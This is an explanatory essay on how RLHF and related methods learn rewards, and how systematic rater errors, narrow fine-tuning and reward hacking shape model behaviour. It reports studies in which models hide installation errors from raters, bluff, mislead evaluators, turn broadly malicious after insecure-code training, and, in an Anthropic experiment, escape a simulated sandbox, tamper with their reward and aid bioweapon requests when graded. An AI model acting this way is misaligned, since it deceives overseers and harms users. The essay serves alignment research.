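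Even a model that had already been through offline DPO improved when it trained on its own summaries, ranked by a reward model with no further human data. Something about learning a reward first helped, and the researchers ruled out several simple explanations. The online and offline versions used the same optimiser and the same penalty for straying, so neither could explain the benefit. Nearly tripling the online version's data by adding prompts had almost no effect, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the search easier. A round of online training still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the benefit didn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data.

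Swamy and colleagues suggest that the benefit arises because a rule for judging summaries may be much simpler than a rule for writing them. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to find simple rules, so the reward model might learn a good rule for judging from a modest number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches through all policies.

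The identity does not show this difference. Computing an implicit reward from a policy takes one logarithm, but computing a policy from a reward is a hard search problem, because it means working out which first word leads to good complete responses, then which second word, and so on. Two descriptions can be mathematically equivalent even though one is much harder to learn from limited data.

If simplicity is the reason, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan, and online training gained about 1 percentage point at most. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. Computing this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows that summary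 can copy it. Online training gave no improvement on this task.

Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between judging and writing might explain why the chatbots differ. They deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately, since their models learned to judge Hamiltonian cycles without being able to find any. They suggest that DPO's reliance on surface wording could also explain its weaker results. The ROUGE-L test can't distinguish between these explanations, because ROUGE-L measures exact word overlap and a learner that relies on wording would be at little disadvantage.

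If the simplicity explanation is right, the advantage would vanish with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine how the model should write in every situation. That holds only if the comparisons cover every situation, including questions whose answers can't be checked.

### Inferring a reward from a chatbot's answers

The theorems apply more literally when an outside auditor tries to infer what a chatbot's developers rewarded. The auditor is doing inverse reinforcement learning, with the chatbot as the demonstrator.

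An auditor who knew β and the model's exact probabilities before and after fine-tuning could use the identity to calculate the reward up to a constant for each prompt, as long as training had reached its optimum. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and an auditor may have only samples of the model's text.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used RLHF with a known reward to make two small Pythia models less toxic, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. They paired non-toxic text from the fine-tuned model with toxic text from the original one and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher. The fitted reward was a weighted sum of the values in the original network's hidden representation, and training penalized a wrong ranking twice as heavily as it rewarded a right one by the same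 margin.

The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the model with 70 million parameters and 89% for the one with 410 million. Both were more accurate than the reward that the researchers had used in RLHF, so neither is a copy of it. They have picked up the general difference between toxic and harmless text, which many rewards share, but may have lost whatever was peculiar to the original. An auditor looking for a flaw in the training reward would care most about those peculiarities.

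Patel and colleagues, whose reconstructed rewards were an earlier example of ambiguity, tried to narrow the range of candidate rewards. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs of responses that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In one version, the preferred response must outscore the other by at least M points in an ordinary pair and by a larger margin in a failure pair. They prove that fewer rewards satisfy the stricter requirement.

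This is true, but the stricter requirement comes from the auditor and not from any new observation of the chatbot. It also doesn't rule out any ranking of the responses that the original requirement allowed, because multiplying all of a reward's scores by a large enough number makes it meet the stricter requirement without changing the order. In practice the method also penalises large weights, so the stricter margins can change which reward it selects. They are therefore a new inductive bias, possibly a good one, but they don't narrow the set of rewards consistent with the data.

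The experiments still suggest that the method is useful. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the recovered reward, it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a reward from the standard method and 4% for the true reward. But a recovered reward can be better at telling harmless responses from toxic ones and still be further from the true reward. Patel and colleagues measured this distance, ignoring differences of scale. The version that was best at telling the responses apart had a distance of 0.822, compared with 0.709 for the corresponding standard method, although they describe it in their discussion as the closest. Another version, which used the true toxicity labels to find failures, had a distance of 0.628.

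Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in *The Alignment Auditor*. They kept a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of picking one. The distribution started wide, and each pair of responses from before and after fine-tuning made some rewards less probable. They divided the pairs into five rounds and updated the distribution after each round.

The distribution narrowed with every round, and the predictions became more accurate. Bou and colleagues then used the average reward from each round to fine-tune the original model. With the first-round average, the model exploited the reward's errors, avoiding toxic words by losing the topic, repeating itself or stopping abruptly. With the averages from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became less toxic to about the same degree as with the true reward. The first-round reward had looked reasonable as a description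 of the fine-tuned model's outputs, but it failed when used for training, which is a much harder test of a reward.

A narrower distribution shows that the data have ruled out more of the rewards the auditor was considering, but not that the true reward was among them. Bou and colleagues considered only weighted sums of a fixed set of features, which they acknowledge is restrictive. If the true reward were more complicated, the distribution could still narrow around a wrong answer.

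They also found that the auditor's uncertainty about a response rose with the response's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This result comes mostly from the formula for the reward. When a reward is a weighted sum with uncertain weights, larger feature values automatically make the score more uncertain, and responses far from the training data tend to have larger values. The uncertainty may still be a useful warning to an auditor.

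All three audits were easier than a real one would be. The models had at most about a billion parameters, a single automatic classifier supplied the whole reward, and the researchers could check their answers against it. Developers of a commercial chatbot may combine sample answers, several reward models and automatic checks, in which case no single reward explains how the finished model differs from the original. These methods also assume that the later response is always better, although fine-tuning can make individual responses worse.

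Even a perfect reconstruction would show only what the developers rewarded, not what the chatbot will do on questions that training left out. The auditor can test that by asking the chatbot such questions. If the auditor suspects bluffing, for example, they could ask for the birthdays of people who don't exist. Any definite date would be a bluff, and the auditor could recognize it without a theory of rewards.

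### Is reward worth studying at all?

Joar Skalse gives a reason to study rewards that applies whether or not a chatbot contains one. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (February 2025), he argues that reward optimisation is the only way of directing AI systems that isn't limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. To invent new strategies and completely outclass them, it needs something like a reward and a way of searching for moves that earn it.

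Skalse expects that people will eventually give an AI system a reward to optimise in a large, open-ended domain. They will then need to know whether the method that produced the reward was reliable. He compares the theory to game theory, which helps explain conflicts even when the people involved have never tried to calculate an equilibrium.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against a different idea, that a system trained with a reward will want that reward. In Turner's example, an agent is rewarded for picking up rubbish. Turner says the reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, such as those for recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it away. Turner thinks this description is usually more accurate than treating the reward as a measure, for the agent, of how good it is to have the rubbish put away.

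The results in this section support the essay's claim that a reward used in training doesn't measure how good outcomes are, and so doesn't by itself describe the trained system's values. DPO trains a policy without a reward signal, yet the identity still produces a reward for that policy. The essay also predicts that trained agents won't come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. This is harder to predict for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, and some reason about what their grader will score highly.

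Skalse and Turner disagree less than their titles suggest. Turner's argument concerns inner alignment, which Skalse's theory leaves aside. Turner's account of training also allows ambiguity. In the bluffing example, a model might admit ignorance on a checkable question because it detects that it lacks the answer, or because it detects both that it lacks the answer and that the question is easy to check. If a network contains both computations, both are active every time the admission earns a reward, so training can strengthen either or both.

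Skalse's argument is strongest for systems that keep using a reward after training. A developer can have a language model write many responses to each prompt and show the user only the one that a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with this method, using up to 128 responses. Such a system contains a separate reward, whatever the language model has learned, and the reward model's mistakes on uncheckable questions directly affect what users see. If the language model bluffs only 5% of the time, the chance that 128 responses include at least one bluff is about 99.9%, and if the reward model scores bluffs above other responses, the user will see one.

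## Training on raters who make mistakes

A reward model that scores bluffs too highly may just have learned what its raters preferred, as it would from unlimited comparisons. In practice, a reward model has limited data and rarely fits every label, so it might not pick up all of its raters' mistakes. Which ones it picks up depends largely on what kind of mistakes they are.

### Raters who see only part of the work

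Raters can be consistently wrong even if they reason carefully, because they often see only part of what a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns from such raters. In their model, a rater sees a record of events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. When the rater compares two records, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, based on the return the rater expects under that belief for each record. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore finds the policy whose records look best to the rater, which may not be the policy that has the highest actual return.

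In one of their examples, an AI agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages before it tries. A hidden failure subtracts another point, because the user would rather know about it, but the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the driver.

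Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped or hid a failure. The total reward is −4 after a visible failure, −5 after a hidden one, and 1 if the agent stopped. The rater averages the last two, so a hidden failure looks like −2.

| What the agent does | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
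| Tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would select the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", where a policy looks better than a reference policy and the rater also overestimates it by more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In this example, hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/6.

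More suspicious raters can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA conceals a failure. The agent should stop, which is worth 1 point, but this rater values stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation and logging the result is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF would therefore select the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the log shows that the agent hid nothing. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

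They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that the same events always leave the same record. If the policy RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, it must show at least one of the two failures when compared with a truly optimal policy. This is because a policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus the rater's average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse must therefore have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. The result also covers DPO, which fits the same comparisons.

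### Allowing for what raters believed

Lang and colleagues considered a learner that knows exactly what a rater believes after seeing each log, and so could try to correct for the rater's mistakes. Even then, the comparisons determine only the rater's average reward over the possible explanations of a log.

A successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off. The true reward is 11 points in both cases. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the rater's comparisons fit equally well with a reward that gives 21 points to success with the messages off and 1 point to success with them on, because the average is still 11. An agent trained on that reward would switch the messages off. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

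Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs chose the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck because the comparisons didn't determine the answer. In the fourth case, the coin-flip installation above, the learner still hid errors. The researchers also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return.

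Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw, because real raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. The rater's score is the sum of the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they value it. Given the rater's beliefs about each example, the learner can find these values by solving simultaneous equations. The scores determine the true return if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed were present.

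One of their examples uses pieces of code. The numbers show how strongly the rater believes each feature is present.

| Code | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Code D contains a security flaw, but the rater misses it. The scores for these four pieces determine the value of the last three features but not the value of security flaws, because the rater never believes that one is present. A reward that gives security flaws a positive value fits the scores just as well as one that penalises them.

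Lang and Forré then add code E, which has the same features as D, but this time the rater spots the flaw. To use invented scores, suppose the rater gives D 2 points and E −4, so a security flaw is worth −6. A learner that is told the rater missed the flaw in D can now infer that D deserves −4 as well. A learner built on the assumption that the rater saw everything has two different scores for identical features, and if it averages the scores, it will value a flaw at −3.

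The same approach could work in the bluffing example if raters caught some bluffs and the learner knew which ones they had missed. The second condition is much harder to meet. The learner would have to assume a model of what raters believe because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, it can't infer one from observing behaviour.

Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a broader model in place of the exact one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the exact model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the broader model, the learner will infer the right return. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one, so the learner may need more varied ratings to remove it. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large language model, but the proposal is preliminary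 and the paper is purely theoretical.

### Which mistakes does a student copy?

Current training methods mostly treat labels as correct, so the learner's inductive bias determines how the wrong ones affect what it learns. The classic experiment on this is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned a language model on labels from a much smaller one. The small model stood in for a human who supervises a more capable AI system.

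The researchers also trained the large model, the student, on correct labels to see how well it could do. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the student trained on the teacher's labels 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%. The student trained on the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including the mistakes, would recover none of it.

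All the models came from the GPT-4 family, which newer models overtook long ago. The student models outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
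| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the one that RLHF depends on, and it had the worst results.

Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its teacher's labels would copy them perfectly and do no better than the teacher. The student therefore has an advantage only if it doesn't fit all the labels. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to pick up the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on the ChatGPT comparisons. But finding the peak requires correct labels, which a developer who has only the teacher's labels wouldn't have.

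Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting other models' errors when fine-tuning data are limited.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the type of mistake but kept the number the same. The students were simple classifiers that used a language model's hidden representation of science questions. The teachers used only part of that representation, so a student could reproduce its teacher's mistakes exactly. These students did little better than their teachers. Students trained on labels with random mistakes instead were far more accurate than those labels.

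The researchers then combined the two by adding random mistakes to one teacher's labels. The students ended up about as accurate as the teacher's original labels. They had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

Unlimited data would also cancel out random mistakes, as long as the right label is more common than the wrong one for every example. But it can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes every time it sees the same example. A finite learner can avoid learning such a mistake, but only if it has trouble finding a pattern that predicts the mistake.

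| Type of mistake | With unlimited data | With limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Random, and less common than the right label | Averages out | Mostly averages out |
| Repeatable and easy to predict | The learner copies it | The learner copies it |
| Repeatable but hard to predict | The learner copies it | The learner may miss it |

So limited data does help, but only under narrow conditions. Burns and colleagues nearly eliminated the advantage by adding the teacher's verdict to each prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", which made the teacher's mistakes trivial to predict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

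The mistakes in the bluffing example are probably easy to predict, because a language model trained on a great deal of human writing may be good at identifying questions that raters can't check. Burns and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. Future models will probably represent human behaviour well, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than the students in the experiment copied the mistakes of small language models.

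Later theoretical work has mostly refined this picture. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate a student's expected gain to how far its predictions differ from its teacher's. They find that a gain is more likely when the student comes close to the teacher's "posterior mean", roughly an average over the teachers that training could have produced. Averaging cancels only the mistakes that vary from one teacher to another, so the mistakes they share remain.

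According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts its usefulness, because only some of its errors pass to the student. Deciding how much to trust each supervisor based only on its errors can therefore produce a much worse student than necessary. For RLHF, this suggests a rater who is often careless may do less harm than one who is usually right but is always fooled by the same trick.

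Theorists disagree about why students beat their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three usual explanations: the student has more capacity, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. The paper looks for a gain without any of these, starting with a case where the student and teacher use the same kind of linear regression and the student is trained to convergence. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that many existing theories describe gains without guaranteeing that practical training methods will achieve them.

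A developer can also change the training objective to reinforce the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's labels. When Burns and colleagues did this with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about.

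Both methods replace some of the teacher's judgement with the student's. This helps if, because of pretraining, the student has a better idea of the right answer than its teacher does. If a chatbot starts out inclined to bluff, reinforcing its confidence could make it bluff more.

### Leaving out the unreliable labels

Developers could avoid misleading labels by training only on questions that raters can check, but the learner would then have to generalize to other questions without labels.

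Burns and colleagues ran a similar experiment with chess, in which they fine-tuned models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested which criterion reward models apply to unfamiliar material. They built 69 tests, each with different examples for training and evaluation. The reward model had to pick the response that followed the instructions better. This work is also old, and its main model was LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023.

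The model did surprisingly well when only the subject changed. After training on Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. One possible explanation is that it had learned to recognise when a response follows instructions.

Other tests used cases where following instructions conflicted with qualities that usually go with it. One prompt was a request to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, with a note that anyone who used them would receive $100. Reward models often gave the response in capitals a higher score. They also tended to score accurate answers higher when the instructions called for inaccurate ones, and their scores reflected some common human misconceptions.

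To understand these choices, Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a simple rule that picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the evaluation examples, and its average accuracy was 66%. The rule therefore described what the reward model had learned slightly better than "follows the instructions" did.

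The researchers doubt that the reward model learned to look for predictability itself. If it had, it should have shared more of the rule's mistakes when the rule worked well on the training examples, but the correlation was only about 0.2. They suggest instead that pretraining makes some features more noticeable, such as whether a response sounds like a helpful and agreeable person, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

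These failures were mostly systematic. Across the 69 tests, LLaMA-30B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with that of a model less than half its size, and 0.74 with that of a much smaller model from a related family. Larger models did no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong standard. Some methods that worked directly with a model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but on 6 of the 15 hardest tests, even the best of these methods scored near or below chance.

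The researchers designed these tests to make reward models fail, so we can't use the failure rates to estimate how often a commercial reward model would go wrong. The tests do show that reward models can learn a different standard from the intended one even when the training labels are mostly right, and models of different sizes made similar mistakes.

### Do real raters reward misleading answers?

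The experiments so far used labels from AI models or from existing datasets. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known attempt to measure what happens with human evaluators, but there are now serious doubts about its results.

The study used two small language models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

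They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it greatly changed the evaluators' judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
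| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. These results look like what the theory predicts when raters' mistakes follow a pattern.

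However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and that this may explain much of the original result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the study's claims.

In their full write-up, they call this empirical evidence partial but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt. In a post about the work, they say they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Given the bugs, the figures in the table deserve little weight unless somebody reproduces them with corrected code.

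*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF, and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% from the original model. All four kinds became substantially more common in a benchmark called Marketplace.

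This fits the idea that raters reward responses that sound good, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier study, because a response full of weasel words can still be correct. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model learned the misleading language from mistakes in the ratings or as a side effect of learning to sound more helpful.

The strongest evidence that learners keep systematic mistakes and discard random ones therefore comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the mistakes. To find out how well it carries over to people, researchers would need human labels that contain natural mistakes, on questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders do the labelling.

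## How far a narrowly trained habit spreads

A model that copies its raters' mistakes may make them only on the kind of question where it learned them, or the habit may spread to other subjects. Researchers can measure the spread by fine-tuning a model on bad answers in one narrow area and then asking it about other subjects. The fine-tuning data contain nothing about those subjects, so how far the habit spreads depends on the model's inductive bias.

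### Insecure code and its controls

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code and their answers. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they expressed malice or encouraged harm. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

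At least two policies fit the training data perfectly. One writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, and the other acts maliciously on every subject. The model's behavior fell between the two, since some of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned but most were not.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*.

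| What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Insecure code, with no warning | About 20% on the selected questions |
| Working code | Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same insecure code | Almost none |

The assistant's answers in the first and third datasets are identical, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause the broad change. The two datasets differ in what the conversation implies about the assistant. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed examples for a teacher is just being helpful.

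In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it well beyond programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each dataset made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Models without safety training changed in the same way, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing earlier refusal training.

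Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader gives one number per answer, which is far less information than a complete sample answer. The models still became misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the pretrained network already represents it.

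### Why the broad solution wins

To look for such a representation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active, which they called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

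Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, because this makes the training answers more probable, and the model also takes on that character's other habits.

This explains how a broad change could happen, but not why the network doesn't learn to give bad advice on only one subject. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied that question in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and ordinary fine-tuning made the models misbehave on many subjects. To confine the bad advice to medicine, they added a penalty for answering differently from the original model on other subjects. This worked, so the network can learn the narrow habit, but it needs something like this penalty to do so.

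They then compared how well the two solutions fit the medical data (their loss), how large a change to the network each requires, and how much the fit suffers when random noise disturbs that change. For a change of a given size, the general solution had a lower loss, and it was more stable under noise.

Mingard and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so their results couldn't show which solutions are common near a pretrained network. These measurements help with that question, because if a solution needs only a small change and tolerates noise, many parameter settings close to the pretrained network probably produce it. Still, the comparison doesn't explain why pretraining made general malice so easy to learn.

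A habit doesn't have to be malicious to spread. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by some of the researchers who found emergent misalignment, describes a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then took on a nineteenth-century outlook more generally, asserting for instance that a woman's proper place is in the home. The training data also fit a modern speaker who likes old bird names, but in human writing, most people who use those names lived in the nineteenth century.

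In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to other questions, although the tastes weren't immoral. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. A developer reading the training data would have had little reason to expect this, so knowing that habits spread along associations from pretraining doesn't always let us predict where they will spread.

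### A Claude model trained to cheat

Most of these experiments used deliberately bad answers. Reinforcement learning can also teach bad habits by accident if a model can pass a task by cheating, which developers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a program that passes certain tests might write one that checks for the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem.

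In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such cheating spreads. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments that previous models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated scenarios based partly on recent security incidents, the model then broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons if this would satisfy a grader.

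In the cybersecurity simulations, the trained model misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows what the trained model would attempt, but not how often it would succeed against real defences.

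As Astral Codex Ten describes the findings, the model that cheated did no worse than an ordinary Opus model on ethical tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, and to escape onto the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But it would do both if the prompt said that its response would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader.

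The training data was consistent with a policy of cheating only in similar environments, cheating whenever there is a grade to gain, or behaving badly everywhere. The model's behaviour was closest to the second. That is much narrower than emergent misalignment, but it isn't very reassuring, because anyone can add a sentence to a prompt saying that the answer will be graded.

The result also complicates the question of whether a model learns to be good or to seek approval. This model seems to have learned to seek approval in graded tasks while keeping something closer to goodness in ordinary conversation. One policy can contain both tendencies, and the context determines which one guides the response.

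Astral Codex Ten suggests an explanation based on the third row of the table above. Insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when a teacher requested it, and passing a test may be a similar excuse for cheating. This is speculation, and the two experiments also differ in the model, the training method and the data.

Other experiments on reward hacking have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems and found no misalignment on their main test, but the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking learned under one system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) could persist under prompts that prohibited it. A model's sense of when it is being graded can also spread from some tasks to others. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that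 a model in training was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to environments that did mention one, and discarded three days of training.

According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Models May Behave Differently In Graded Episodes*, by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, proposes that reflexes spread from training to everyday use, while elaborate plans to win a reward stay in graded tasks. A reflex is something a model does without reasoning about it, such as writing in a clickbait style. If this is right, a model that bluffs by reflex, supplying a definite date for any birthday, would do so everywhere, whereas a calculated bluff to please a grader might disappear when no grader seemed to be present. The proposal rests mostly on Nostalgebraist's everyday experience with recent models, so it is better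 treated as a hypothesis to test.

The 80 environments also exposed the model to flaws in an unusually concentrated form. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic considers the experiment a plausible proxy for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking, but a normal run would mix the flawed environments with many sound ones. When Anthropic reviewed its production mix that spring, it flagged just over 10% of the environments for problems of various kinds.

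### The same answers under a different instruction

If a teacher's request can stop a habit from spreading, developers might be able to use the same effect deliberately. Two groups proposed this in October 2025 and called it "inoculation prompting". The developer leaves the training answers unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction after training.

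Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when it answered questions on other topics. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the resulting model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, the model answered in normal lower-case Spanish.

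They then applied the method to insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and broad misalignment almost disappeared. The model still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so in this case inoculation stopped the habit from spreading but didn't remove it. A more specific instruction, which described a model whose code often contains subtle errors, also worked. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors failed, which shows that the instruction's meaning matters.

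Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the training answers less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives the training answers a low probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish normally and a 90% chance when told to. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The instruction therefore removes most of the loss that training would otherwise reduce by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish.

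Adding the instruction to every example removes ordinary prompts from the support of the training data, so the data no longer show how the model should respond to them. Inoculation therefore leaves more of the model's behavior undetermined than ordinary fine-tuning does. It helps because the original model already responds well to ordinary prompts, and fine-tuning puts little pressure on those responses to change.

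Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that inoculation prompting reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of useful skills. For reward hacking, their instruction asked for code that worked only on the supplied test cases. Instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it, so developers can compare instructions without training a model on each one.

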